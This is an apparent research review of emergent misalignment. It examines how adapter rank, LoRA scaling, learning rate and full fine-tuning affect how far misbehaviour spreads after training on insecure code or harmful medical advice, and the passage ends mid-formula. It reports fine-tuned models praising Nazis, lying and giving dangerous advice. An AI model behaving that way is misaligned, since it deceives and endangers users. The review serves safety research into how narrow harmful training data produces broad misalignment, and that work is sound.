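# How fine-tuning method, adapter rank and learning rate affect how broadly a trained behavior spreads

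## How fine-tuning changes a model, and what it means for a behavior to spread

Fine-tuning is further training of a model that can already converse and program, using a smaller set of examples to change how it responds. Emergent misalignment is broad misbehavior that appears in a language model after fine-tuning on narrowly harmful examples. Jan Betley and colleagues described it in 2025, using a training set that paired 6,000 ordinary programming requests with code that contained security holes. No text in the examples acknowledged the holes. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that models fine-tuned on this set praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming.

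The models misbehaved in only some of their answers. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, give the original rates as roughly 20% of answers for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 4.7% for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model specialized in code. They report a rate of about 50% for the later GPT-4.1.

Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control sets. The first paired the same requests with secure code, and the second, educational set kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for it for a legitimate purpose. Neither set produced broad misalignment in the original tests. The team hypothesized that insecure code implies no malice when the user has asked for it. Dubiński and colleagues, several of whom worked on the first study, later qualified the result for the educational set. GPT-4.1 trained on that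 set gave almost no misaligned answers to plain questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the questions were wrapped in classroom language like that of the training data. For GPT-4o trained the same way, the figure was only 0.3%.

Other groups have since repeated the main experiment, with mixed results. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports a consistent rise in misalignment on six benchmarks for GPT-4o, but cites earlier work that found none in Qwen3-32B. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), alignment scores fell after insecure-code training in all four model families tested. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment with risky financial advice but found it sensitive to surface features of the data. Their misaligned model seemed to recover permanently after a few dozen safe examples, but the safe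 answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, they could misalign the recovered model again.

In a post, *Open problems in emergent misalignment*, members of the original team asked why the models did not learn to write insecure code and nothing else. They contrasted a general solution ("be emergently misaligned") with a narrow one ("write insecure code only"). In this report, a broad solution is a change to the model that alters its behavior in most contexts, while a narrow solution alters it only in the training context. Both can produce the same insecure code on the training prompts, so a good fit to the training data does not show which one the model has learned. The team's partial answer was that the behavior spread less when the training data was less diverse. They had fine-tuned all their open models with LoRA, a restricted method that takes less compute,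 and they listed fine-tuning that could change every weight as an experiment they had not run and whose result they did not know.

A commenter on the post, dfranke, argued that a model's grasp of human values is complicated but its disposition to act on them may be quite simple, so reversing that disposition should be easier than learning one specific bad habit. On this view, a restricted update would tend toward the broad solution, while one with more capacity would be more likely to learn the specific habit. Testing whether low-capacity updates favor broad, reusable solutions requires careful definitions of "capacity" and "broad".

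### What training does to the weights

A language model computes its output by passing vectors through a stack of layers, each of which multiplies them by large matrices. The entries of these matrices are the model's weights. Fine-tuning changes the weights, and the update is the new weights minus the old ones.

The changes come in small steps. At each step the training program takes a batch of examples and computes the loss, a number that is high when the model assigns low probability to the example answers. It then computes the gradient, which gives the direction in weight space that raises the loss fastest, and moves the weights the opposite way:

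new weights = old weights − η × gradient

The factor η is the learning rate. Most experiments use a refinement called Adam, which rescales each weight's movement according to its recent gradients, but η still sets the size of the step. An epoch is one pass through the whole training set. The original team fine-tuned GPT-4o for one epoch with batches of four, so 6,000 examples took 1,500 steps.

In full fine-tuning every weight may change. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), who introduced the restricted alternative in *LoRA*, point out the cost: the update is as large as the model itself, and a separate copy must exist for every task. Their low-rank adapter leaves the original matrix W frozen and trains a pair of thin matrices, A and B, whose product is added to it:

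W′ = W + s·BA

If W turns an input of width k into an output of width d, then A has r rows and k columns, and B has d rows and r columns. The number r is the rank, and s is a fixed scale. What the rank restricts is easier to see with the product written out for an input x:

s·BAx = s·(b₁(a₁·x) + b₂(a₂·x) + … + bᵣ(aᵣ·x))

Each row aᵢ of A measures how much of one direction is present in the input, and the adapter adds the matching column bᵢ of B to the output in proportion to that amount. A rank-one adapter can therefore read only one input direction at its matrix and add only one output direction, in varying amounts. A rank-32 adapter has 32 such pairs. Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so the adapter doesn't change the model's output at first. After training, the product BA can be merged into W, which leaves a model of the original size and speed.

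### The scale, and why it complicates comparisons of rank

Hu and colleagues set s = α/r, where α is a constant the experimenter picks. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual reason for dividing by r. Without the division, doubling the rank would roughly double the size of the update, and each change of rank would require a new learning rate.

Kalajdzievski (2023) argues in *A Rank Stabilization Scaling Factor for Fine-Tuning with LoRA* that the scale s = α/r overcorrects for rank and should be s = α/√r instead. One step of plain gradient descent shows why. The gradient for B is multiplied by s, so the first step moves B in proportion to s. The adapter's output multiplies B by s again and sums over r components, so the output changes in proportion to s²·r. With s = α/r, this equals α²/r and shrinks as the rank rises, whereas s = α/√r keeps it at α² for every rank.

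Kalajdzievski then trained Llama 2 on 20,000 instruction-following examples at ranks from 4 to 2,048. Under the standard α/r scale, all ranks ended at about the same loss. Under the √r scale, known as rank-stabilized LoRA, higher ranks reached lower loss, and no learning rate at rank 4 under the standard scale matched them. So an experiment that uses α/r and finds no effect of rank may have found none only because that scale slowed learning in its high-rank adapters.

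Holding α fixed across ranks can also mislead. If α stays at 64 while the rank goes from 1 to 32, the standard scale falls from 64 to 2, and the rank-stabilized scale falls from 64 to about 11. Hu and colleagues observe that changing α under Adam is roughly the same as changing the learning rate, so a sweep over rank with α fixed also resembles a sweep over learning rate. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) finds that some researchers fix α at 32 or 64, while others set it to r or 2r, which holds s at 1 or 2 under the standard rule. Rao and colleagues' two setups differ in several settings at once. One uses a single rank-one adapter with α = 256 and a learning rate of 2×10⁻⁵, and the other uses a set of rank-32 adapters with α = 64 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁵.

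### How many parameters an adapter has

An adapter of rank r on a matrix with input width k and output width d has r(k + d) trainable parameters, against k·d weights in the matrix. Qwen2.5-32B, the model in several of the experiments on rank, makes a good worked case. A copy of its configuration file on Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, lists 64 layers, a hidden width of 5,120, an intermediate width of 27,648, 40 query heads and 8 key-value heads. Each head has width 5,120/40 = 128, so the key and value matrices have an output width of 8 × 128 = 1,024, the figure that *Reviser* (2026) also derives. Each layer has seven linear matrices:

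| Matrix | Input → output width | Weights in the matrix | Adapter parameters per unit of rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 5,120 → 5,120 | 26,214,400 | 10,240 |
| Key | 5,120 → 1,024 | 5,242,880 | 6,144 |
| Value | 5,120 → 1,024 | 5,242,880 | 6,144 |
| Attention output | 5,120 → 5,120 | 26,214,400 | 10,240 |
| MLP gate | 5,120 → 27,648 | 141,557,760 | 32,768 |
| MLP up | 5,120 → 27,648 | 141,557,760 | 32,768 |
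| MLP down | 27,648 → 5,120 | 141,557,760 | 32,768 |
| One layer | | 487,587,840 | 131,072 |

Over 64 layers, this comes to 8,388,608 adapter parameters per unit of rank, or 268,435,456 at rank 32. The Hugging Face model card *Qwen2.5 32B* lists 32.5 billion parameters in total, so the rank-32 adapters amount to about 0.8% of the model and the rank-one adapters to about 0.03%. The *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (2024) gives the same widths and head counts for the code-specialized version.

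Whether a rank-one setup has low capacity depends on how many matrices it adapts. Rank-one adapters on every matrix make 448 rank-one updates and have about 8.4 million trainable parameters, or about 1,400 for each of the 6,000 training examples. A rank-one adapter on a single MLP matrix has 32,768 parameters, 256 times fewer, but papers call both setups rank one.

Nobody outside OpenAI can do this calculation for GPT-4o. The original team wrote in a post that OpenAI's fine-tuning service must use some parameter-efficient method, though they did not know which. But *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* describes the same service as full-weight fine-tuning. The best-known result in the field therefore cannot support or refute any claim about rank, so the evidence has to come from open models.

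### How experimenters score misalignment

Most of the experiments use the same eight open-ended questions from Betley and colleagues, none of which refers to code. One is about how to make a quick buck, and another is about what the model would wish for. Experimenters sample many answers to each question, and a second language model rates every answer from 0 to 100, separately for alignment with human values and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if its alignment score is below 30 and its coherence score is at least 50 (or above 50 in some papers). *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) explains that the coherence condition is needed because gibberish can also score low on alignment.

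The measured rate of misalignment depends on the denominator. Betley and colleagues divided the number of misaligned answers by the number of coherent answers, whereas Drake and Eberstadt divide by all answers. When Drake and Eberstadt reran the original recipe on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, they got 19 misaligned answers out of 400, of which roughly 290 were coherent. That is a rate of 4.8% by their method and 6.6% by the original one. The gap grows as coherence falls, and it can even reverse a comparison. For example, if one model gives 90 coherent answers out of 100, 9 of them misaligned, and another gives 30 coherent answers out of 100, 6 of them misaligned, the first model is worse when measured over all answers (9% to 6%), but the second is worse when measured over coherent answers (20% to 10%).

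Models fine-tuned on code often reply to ordinary questions with a program, which complicates evaluation. In their main experiments on insecure code, Dubiński and colleagues discard these replies before applying the two thresholds. The judge's instructions also differ between papers. Dubiński and colleagues let the judge label an answer as code or as a refusal instead of scoring it, while *Semantic Containment* uses shorter prompts from Turner and colleagues (2025) that request only a number.

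Measured rates of misalignment vary even when the judge and training recipe stay the same. The original team warns in a post that models trained identically except for the random seed differ in how misaligned they become, and that tiny changes to the questions can have large effects. Dubiński and colleagues twice trained GPT-4.1 on the original insecure answers, with three seeds each time. The average rate was 57.7% in one set of runs and 35.8% in the other. The main difference was which prompts had passed a filter (about 4,500 in the first set and 5,900 in the second). A gap of a few percentage points between two fine-tuning methods, each with a single run, is therefore weak evidence that the methods differ.

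### Strength and breadth

The eight questions measure only what happens outside the training domain. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, measure two rates. The in-domain rate is how often the trained behavior appears on prompts like those in training. The out-of-domain rate is how often it appears on prompts from domains that were not in the training data. For a model trained on bad medical advice, the in-domain rate could be the share of unsafe answers to new medical questions, and the out-of-domain rate could be the share of unsafe answers to questions about home repairs.

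Suppose method X produces a model with an in-domain rate of 90% and an out-of-domain rate of 30%, and method Y produces one with 40% and 10%. Y's lower out-of-domain rate doesn't show that it is the safer method, because its model has also learned less of what the data taught. A fair comparison would train with Y until its in-domain rate also reaches 90%. If the out-of-domain rate is then 30%, the two methods spread the behavior equally and Y was just slower. If it is 12%, Y produces a narrower solution.

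Breadth is how much of the behavior appears out of domain at a given in-domain rate. Dividing one rate by the other measures this poorly, because rates cannot exceed 100% and need not rise in proportion. In the example, Y has the lower ratio (0.25 against 0.33), but the two methods could still be equally broad. Mukherjee and colleagues instead compare the two rates across many training runs, and they report that several common settings reduce spread mainly by weakening in-domain learning. For insecure code, the in-domain rate is the share of programming answers that contain a vulnerability. If a paper omits it, readers cannot tell whether the model learned the behavior narrowly or just learned it weakly.

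The domains also have no sharp border between them. After training on the educational set, GPT-4.1's behavior looked narrow when the questions were worded plainly and less narrow when they used the classroom wording, even though the questions still had nothing to do with code.

### Covert data, overt data and the misalignment direction

Two kinds of harmful training data recur in this literature. Covert data are harmful examples whose text does not signal harm. The standard case is insecure code, where the answer to an ordinary request is a working program with a security flaw, such as an opening for SQL injection (which lets an attacker run commands on a database) or a file that any user can alter. Overt data are examples whose text recommends harm. The usual set, which Drake and Eberstadt attribute to Turner and colleagues, contains 7,049 answers to health questions that give harmful advice,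 with a matching set of good advice as a control.

With covert data, a model can connect the training examples with harm only if it can already recognize a vulnerability. The commenter dfranke found that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gave misaligned answers a third as often as the 32-billion-parameter one, and suspected this was because the smaller model didn't recognize much of the insecure code as harmful. That explanation is an untested guess, but it is a reason not to assume that results on one kind of data carry over to the other.

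As a model processes text, each layer adds to a running vector of internal values called activations. In Qwen2.5-32B, this vector has 5,120 entries. To find the misalignment direction, researchers subtract the mean activations over aligned responses from the mean activations over misaligned responses. Some researchers call the result a persona direction because they think it represents a character the model can adopt.

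Drake and Eberstadt use the misalignment direction to measure which way fine-tuning has moved a model. They run a fixed set of prompts through the model before and after training, take the difference in mean activations (the drift), and compute the cosine between the drift and the misalignment direction. A cosine of 1 means the whole drift lies along the direction, 0 means none of it does, and a negative value means training moved the model the other way. Small values can still be meaningful, since the cosine between two random directions in 5,120 dimensions typically has a magnitude of about 0.014. But real activations are less evenly spread than random vectors, so chance alignments can be larger.

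Cosine similarity is only correlational evidence, so they also tested the effect of adding and removing the direction. Adding it to the activations of a model that shared only its pretraining with the source model produced misaligned answers 2.83% of the time, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. Removing it from a model trained on overt data cut the misalignment rate from 21% to 10%. The direction therefore has some causal effect on misaligned answers, but about half of the second model's misalignment remained without it.

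## Two experiments that vary adapter rank on insecure code

*Open problems in emergent misalignment* lists rank and quantization among the settings the original team wanted others to vary. Two experiments have since varied rank on the insecure-code data. Chris Cundy of FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization, published one in June 2025, and Drake and Eberstadt published the other in July 2026. Both found less misalignment at their highest ranks than at some lower rank, but their results differ at the lowest ranks, where Cundy found little misalignment and Drake and Eberstadt found the most.

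### Cundy's hypothesis and sweep

Cundy (2025) argues in *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* that this training mainly amplifies a misaligned persona the model already has, rather than teaching it misalignment. On this account, an adapter has limited room to build features specific to the task, so it can make insecure code more likely most effectively by strengthening an existing feature that favors such code. Cundy compares this to method acting.

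He expected misalignment to peak at an intermediate rank. He reasoned that a very low-rank adapter can't learn anything new, so the model should change little. A very high-rank adapter should approximate full fine-tuning and learn insecure coding as a separate skill, without relying on the persona. An intermediate-rank adapter would have enough capacity to amplify the persona but too little to learn the skill.

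The hypothesis alone doesn't imply that misalignment is lower at the lowest ranks. If amplifying an existing feature takes very little capacity, even a rank-one adapter might be enough, and misalignment would then be highest at rank one and fall as rank increases. The idea that limited capacity causes misalignment is therefore compatible with a peak in the middle of the range or at the bottom, but it more firmly predicts that misalignment falls at high rank.

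Cundy fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct with the original team's code at 18 ranks from 2 to 512. He used three random seeds per rank, which makes 54 models. For each model he measured the loss on insecure-code examples held out from training and the rate of misaligned answers on the original team's questions. (He also tried the team's "evil numbers" dataset, but saw no emergent misalignment from it.)

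The loss on held-out code fell steadily as the rank rose, so the higher-rank adapters learned the task better. On average, misalignment was low at low ranks, peaked at a rank of around 50 and then fell. The rates were small, around 2%.

Most of the effect came from two questions, one about the model's wish and one about making a quick buck. With eight equally weighted questions, if only those two produced misaligned answers, an average of 2% would mean about 8% on each. Results for the wish question followed the predicted curve, but two other questions, in which the user has had enough of her husband or asks about gender roles, showed different patterns. Extra ranks and seeds do little to reduce this dependence on a few questions, since every model answered the same ones. Cundy is unsure whether the peak is a fundamental result or a quirk of those questions.

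Misalignment also remained statistically significant at high ranks. Cundy points out that this should not happen if the constraint were the only cause and high-rank adapters behaved like unconstrained training.

Two features of the experiment could have caused part of the fall above rank 50 without any change in the model's values. The first is that models with lower loss more often answered ordinary questions with a code snippet. The judge tended to rate these answers as less coherent, so more of them failed the coherence threshold. Since loss fell as rank rose, the threshold probably removed more answers at high rank.

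The other is quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits to save memory. Cundy's training library could not split the model across several processors, so he used 4-bit quantization for the five ranks above 192. (The same limit prevented full fine-tuning, which would have shown where the curve ends.) In a blog post, *Replication of Betley et al. (2025)*, a 4-bit run on the same Coder model at rank 32 produced a tendency to answer in code but no emergent misalignment. This is weak evidence that quantization reduces misalignment, since the post has no unquantized run for comparison. Still, quantization could explain a fall that began only above rank 192, but not one between ranks 64 and 192.

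### Drake and Eberstadt's rank ladder

Drake and Eberstadt trained one adapter at each of four ranks on Qwen2.5-32B, the general-purpose model from the same family. They sampled 800 answers per model to the eight standard questions.

| Rank | Misaligned, of all answers | Misaligned, of coherent prose | Insecure code | Coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 15.8% | 1.4% | 79% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 10.9% | 3.2% | 86% |
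| 32 | 5.1% | 6.6% | 1.4% | 92% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 3.1% | 5.4% | 93% |

Broad misalignment fell with each increase in rank. Sampling error alone cannot explain the difference between rank 1 and rank 64. With 800 answers, the 95% interval is about 8.4% to 12.7% at rank 1 and about 0.7% to 2.3% at rank 64. The intervals for ranks 1 and 8 overlap, as do those for ranks 8 and 32.

These intervals don't include variation between training runs, because the ladder has only one seed per rank. Other results in the paper suggest that this variation is large. Drake and Eberstadt trained more rank-32 adapters on insecure code with different seeds, and one of these models gave only one misaligned answer among 251 coherent prose answers (0.4%). By the same measure, the rate was 6.6% for the ladder's rank-32 model and 3.1% even for its rank-64 model. The comparison is rough because the paper doesn't specify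 whether the 0.4% run started from the base model or the instruct model (the version with further training to follow instructions). But if two runs at the same rank can differ this much, the ladder's smooth decline may be partly due to luck.

The prose-only column addresses the formatting problem that Cundy also met. Drake and Eberstadt report that the share of prose answers dropped from about 80% to 12% along the ladder, and a model that answers in code has fewer chances to express misaligned views. Misalignment also fell within coherent prose, from 15.8% to 3.1%, so the switch to code cannot account for the whole trend. However, the figure for rank 64 may rest on very few answers. If 12% was the prose share at that rank, there were about 96 prose answers and only three of them were misaligned, so most of the ten misaligned answers at rank 64 were code. If all ten were prose, there must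 have been about 320 coherent prose answers, and the 12% probably belongs to full fine-tuning, which they treat as the top of the ladder.

The insecure-code column is the closest measure to an in-domain rate in this experiment. Drake and Eberstadt interpret its noisy rise, from 1.4% to 5.4%, as a sign that higher-rank adapters learned the narrow skill better. That would fit the falling loss in Cundy's experiment, but the column is weak evidence because rank 32 scored no higher than rank 1. The paper also does not define the column's denominator. In a different experiment, it reports that 27.8% of a rank-32 adapter's coherent code was insecure.

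There are too few insecure answers to conclude that the rank-32 solution is narrower than the rank-1 solution, even though the two have the same measured in-domain rate and rank 32 has half the broad misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt ran a better in-domain test on another model, Google's Gemma-2-27B, using 51 prompts that forced it to write code. About 21% of its answers were insecure, compared with about 10% for the control, while its broad misalignment was only 1.7%, compared with 0.5%. Running the same test at each of the four ranks would show whether all the adapters had learned the behavior equally well.

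Drake and Eberstadt tested the same series of ranks on the 14B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5. Misalignment stayed at or below about 2% at every rank, with no peak at low rank. They conclude that the effect is specific to the 32B model and not a general result of low-rank training. A low-rank update is therefore not enough to cause broad misalignment, even within one model family. They attribute the difference to the smaller models either lacking the directions through which a low-rank adapter brings out the persona or not using them in training. Another possibility is that the smaller models recognize less of the code as harmful, in line with dfranke's guess about the 7B model.

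### Adapters against full fine-tuning

Cundy did not test full fine-tuning, but Drake and Eberstadt compared it with rank-32 adapters on the same insecure code. They started from both the base and the instruct model, and for each case they also trained a control on secure answers to the same programming requests. Subtracting the control's misalignment from the insecure model's removes any that comes from fine-tuning on code in general.

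| Method and starting model | Misaligned after insecure code | Insecure minus secure, percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Rank-32 adapters, instruct | 3.41% | +3.31 (0.84 to 6.28) |
| Rank-32 adapters, base | 1.84% | +1.41 (0.47 to 2.78) |
| Full fine-tuning, instruct | 0.34% | +0.16 (−0.06 to 0.47) |
| Full fine-tuning, base | 0.06% | −0.03 (−0.28 to 0.16) |

Only the adapters produced more misalignment than their controls. The adapters' intervals are wide because they account for differences between the eight questions as well as between answers. Drake and Eberstadt report that the contrast between adapters and full fine-tuning held across four matched seeds, with full fine-tuning near zero in every one, so it is much better supported than the ladder. The contrast also appeared in the base model, so the instruct model's extra training can't be the cause. They also found that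 the adapters moved the model's activations toward the misalignment direction, while full fine-tuning moved them away from it.

The two methods used different learning rates, 10⁻⁵ for the adapters and 2×10⁻⁵ for full fine-tuning. To check whether poor settings had hidden the effect, Drake and Eberstadt varied the learning rate of full fine-tuning from 10⁻⁵ to 5×10⁻⁵ and its length from one to three epochs. Misalignment among coherent prose answers never exceeded 1.6%. They don't report varying the adapter settings in a similar way, so the size of the gap could still depend on those settings.

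Fully fine-tuned models answer mostly in code, which leaves few prose answers to judge. Drake and Eberstadt addressed this by varying the prompt for a fully fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, the model Cundy had used. Under the plain template, only 26% of its answers were prose, and none of the 38 coherent ones was misaligned. When the prompt asked the model to reason step by step, about 90% of answers were prose, and at most 1.8% (2 of 114) were misaligned. With the model's usual chat format and no request for reasoning, 1 of 104 coherent prose answers was misaligned. These results are the closest available substitute for the full fine-tuning result missing from Cundy's sweep. But the peak misalignment rate in that sweep was only around 2%, so samples of this size can't show that full fine-tuning produces a lower rate.

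The evidence that full fine-tuning taught the model to write insecure code is weaker than the headline contrast suggests. In one full fine-tuning run on insecure code, the final insecure-code rate was 10.8%, compared with 9.7% in the matching run on secure code. The judge's average security score for the code fell during both runs, from 77 to 32 with insecure data and from 73 to 37 with secure data. The insecure run ended with a lower score, as expected if the model had learned the behavior, but the difference is small. Full fine-tuning may have taught the model to write insecure code without any broader effect, or it may not have taught it much about writing insecure code.

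### Where the two curves differ

Both experiments suggest that rates fall at high rank, but the fall starts at different ranks. Cundy's rates rise until about rank 50 and then begin to fall. Drake and Eberstadt's rates fall from the lowest rank tested and are almost zero at rank 64, the highest they tested. Over the range that both experiments covered, the trends therefore mostly run in opposite directions.

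The difference in models is a poor explanation for the different results. Betley, Tan and colleagues found in *Emergent Misalignment* that the effects were strongest in GPT-4o and in the Coder model that Cundy used, so that model is not unusually resistant. Drake and Eberstadt's rerun of the original recipe gave 4.8%, close to the general-purpose model's 5.1% at rank 32. Under the capacity argument, the Coder model should peak at a lower rank than the general-purpose model, because it already knows more about programming and should need less new capacity to learn insecure coding.

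Cundy's rates of around 2% are less than half of what Drake and Eberstadt found with the same Coder model at rank 32. This unexplained difference is as large as many of the differences between ranks that the two experiments try to interpret.

The prompt template probably accounts for some of the difference in overall misalignment rates. Drake and Eberstadt trained and tested with a plain text template so that they could treat the base and instruct models identically. When they used the usual chat format for a rank-32 model instead, misalignment fell from 4.8% to 2.1%, which is close to Cundy's figures. Cundy used code from the original team, who used the chat template. The template could also explain why misalignment falls with rank in Drake and Eberstadt's experiment but rises in Cundy's, but only if the chat format suppresses misalignment much more at rank 1 than at rank 32. This remains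 possible, because Drake and Eberstadt do not report results across ranks in the chat format.

The share of answers given as code can't easily explain the disagreement at low ranks either. In both experiments, code answers became more common as learning improved, which would lower the measured rate at high ranks. This could exaggerate the fall that both groups saw, but it could not produce the low rates at the bottom of Cundy's range, where the models were least likely to answer in code.

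Other results are hard to reconcile with Cundy's explanation for those low rates, which is that the adapters had too little capacity to change much. Rank-2 adapters on every matrix of this model have about 16.8 million trainable parameters, twice as many as the rank-1 adapters with which Drake and Eberstadt got their highest rate. The post *emergent misalignment on a budget* reports emergent misalignment in the same Coder model from adapters on a single layer, which would have only 4.2 million parameters even at rank 32 on all seven of the layer's matrices. The low-rank models in Cundy's sweep may still have changed too little during training, because how much a model changes depends on the learning rate and the scale as well as on capacity.

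### Rank and step size

Drake and Eberstadt used rank-stabilized adapters, whose output is multiplied by α/√r, where r is the rank. They report α = 64 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ for their rank-32 runs, but they don't give α for the ladder in the main text or the appendix. They describe rank as the only setting that varies along the ladder, so α probably stayed fixed. If it stayed at 64, the multiplier fell from 64 at rank 1 to 8 at rank 64. Raising the rank would then have given the adapter more directions while also reducing the weight given to each.

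The eightfold multiplier didn't necessarily make the rank-1 adapter's overall steps eight times as large, because the rank-64 adapter adds up 64 pairs of directions instead of one. Under plain gradient descent the two effects cancel, which is why Kalajdzievski chose the √r scale.

Adam gives a different result. On the first step it moves every entry of the matrix B by about the learning rate η, however large or small the gradient was, so the multiplier affects the output change only once instead of twice. On the example that produced the gradient, all r pairs push the output the same way, so the change is proportional to η·s·r, or η·α·√r. With α fixed at 64, the four ranks compare as follows:

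| Rank | Multiplier s | First output change, gradient descent (rank 1 = 1) | First output change, Adam (rank 1 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 22.6 | 1 | 2.8 |
| 32 | 11.3 | 1 | 5.7 |
| 64 | 8 | 1 | 8 |

On other inputs the pairs may partly cancel, which brings the Adam figures closer to 1. So the rank-one adapter moves the model further along its single direction, but at the start of training its total effect on the output is no larger than the rank-64 adapter's and may be several times smaller. The confound could work either way. A large change along one direction might produce broad misalignment at low rank, or the high-rank adapters might have trained faster and got further with the narrow task, as they would with a higher learning rate. Later steps are harder to predict because A changes as well as B.

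The ladder contains some indirect evidence about how far each model moved. Drake and Eberstadt put the total drift in activations at about 88 units for the rank-1 model, and their figures imply about 79 for the rank-32 instruct model. That difference of about 12% is unlikely to fully explain why the rank-1 model was misaligned twice as often. Only 79% of the rank-1 model's answers were coherent, compared with 92% at rank 32, which suggests that the low-rank update disrupted the model more for a similar amount of movement. A large multiplier on a single direction could cause that extra disruption.

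Cundy does not report α or the learning rate. *Replication of Betley et al. (2025)*, which aims to copy the original setup, uses rank-stabilized adapters with α = 64 at rank 32. If Cundy used that recipe and changed only the rank, his multiplier fell from 45 at rank 2 to 2.8 at rank 512. Drake and Eberstadt would then have used the same multiplier as Cundy at any given rank, so the scale could not explain why their curves differ from his.

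But if he kept α at twice the rank, another common choice, the multiplier would have risen with rank. Under Adam, the first change in output at rank 2 would then have been about 1/64 of that at rank 32. His lowest-rank models would have barely trained, and the rising half of his curve would reflect weak learning instead of a minimum capacity for misalignment. His held-out loss fell steadily with rank, which fits both explanations equally well. Telling them apart would require tuning the learning rate separately at each rank and comparing models that show the trained behavior equally often in-domain.

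## Whether full fine-tuning behaves like an adapter of very high rank

Drake and Eberstadt treat full fine-tuning as the highest rank in their comparison when they discuss behavior, but they also argue that it is a different operation from training an adapter, even one of unlimited rank. Its near-zero misalignment supports the claim that more capacity keeps the behavior narrow if full fine-tuning acts like an adapter of very high rank, but the result may have little to do with capacity if the two methods differ in some other way.

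An adapter whose rank equals the smaller dimension of its weight matrix can represent any update to that matrix, so it has as much capacity as full fine-tuning. Training can still lead the two methods to different updates. Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to the whole matrix. One small step of plain gradient descent changes the matrix by

full fine-tuning: −ηG

adapter: −ηs²(G·AᵀA + BBᵀ·G)

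where Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns swapped. B starts at zero, so at first only the G·AᵀA term matters, and the adapter follows the ordinary gradient filtered through the random matrix A. As B grows, the other term adds movement along output directions that B already uses. An adapter of any rank therefore tends to reinforce directions it has started to use, while full fine-tuning has no such term. Adam changes the details, but it still moves A and B instead of the matrix itself.

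### Learning and forgetting on ordinary tasks

In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B on programming and mathematics, using both LoRA and full fine-tuning. They searched for a good learning rate for each method and used adapters of rank 16, 64 and 256 on every matrix. After four epochs on about 110,000 programming exercises, the models with adapters solved 35.8%, 41.7% and 49.8% of a standard set of test problems, respectively. Full fine-tuning reached 49.7% after eight epochs, so rank 256 matched it. When they trained on 20 billion tokens of Python code, rank 256 reached only 22.4%, compared with 26.3% for full fine-tuning.

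They also measured forgetting, using the average score on three tests of commonsense and science reasoning. After training on the programming exercises, full fine-tuning scored 41.4% and the rank-64 adapter scored 50.9%. This comparison alone is unfair because the rank-64 adapter had learned less, but the rank-256 adapter forgot less than full fine-tuning even at similar programming accuracy. The advantage disappeared in mathematics, where rank 256 scored 56.7% and full fine-tuning 55.9% after 16 epochs, and full fine-tuning offered a slightly better trade-off between learning and forgetting.

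Forgetting is a change outside the training domain, so it is a rough analogue of breadth. Neither full fine-tuning nor adapter training is narrower in general. In programming, full fine-tuning did more damage to unrelated abilities, whereas in Drake and Eberstadt's experiment the adapters spread misalignment.

Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article by John Schulman, is more favorable to adapters. It compares full fine-tuning with adapters of rank 1 to 512 on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, with a separate learning-rate search for every condition. On instruction and reasoning data, high-rank adapters and full fine-tuning reduced the loss at about the same pace. Low-rank adapters kept up at first but then fell behind, and those with higher rank did so later. According to the article, adapters must cover all layers, especially the MLP matrices, and have enough capacity for the information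 in the dataset to match full fine-tuning.

The second condition allows a rough check on the insecure-code experiments. Thinking Machines cites earlier work in which networks stored about two bits per parameter, and estimates that typical training text contains about one bit of information per token. Rank-one adapters on every matrix of Qwen2.5-32B have about 8.4 million parameters, so by this estimate they could store 16.8 million bits, or 2,800 bits for each of the 6,000 examples. That is enough to memorize the whole dataset even if each answer were 2,800 tokens long, which is probably far longer than the typical program in it. The storage figure describes very long training, so it doesn't show that one epoch would be enough to memorize the dataset. But if low capacity causes broad misalignment, the reason is more likely that training has difficulty reaching the narrow solution than that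 the adapter is too small to represent it.

Full fine-tuning and adapters differ more in their best learning rates than in their best losses. Thinking Machines found that the best rate for adapters was about 10 times the best rate for full fine-tuning. This ratio held across 14 models, and Thinking Machines cannot yet explain it. Preliminary evidence suggests a ratio of about 15 for runs under roughly 100 steps. Biderman and colleagues also recommend a rate about 10 times as high for adapters. Drake and Eberstadt, by contrast, used half the full fine-tuning rate for their adapters.

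The scale s makes up for most of this apparent twentyfold mismatch. At rank 32, Thinking Machines' settings give s = 1, while Drake and Eberstadt's give s = 11.3. At a fixed rank under Adam, the first change in a matrix's output is proportional to η·s. This product was about 1.1×10⁻⁴ for Drake and Eberstadt's adapters, whereas the recommended ten times their full fine-tuning rate, with s = 1, would give 2×10⁻⁴. Their adapters therefore started at a little over half the recommended pace. This correction applies only to the start of training, because the matrix A still moved at the low learning rate. The comparison also assumes that 2×10⁻⁵ was a suitable learning rate for full fine-tuning.

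An experiment on an ordinary task suggests that raising an adapter's rank doesn't remove every difference from full fine-tuning. Using 10,000 reasoning examples, Thinking Machines found that large batches hurt adapters more than full fine-tuning, and that a higher rank didn't close the gap. They attribute the gap to training the adapter as a product of two matrices.

The other finding concerns structure. Any matrix can be written as a sum of rank-one pieces,

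W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

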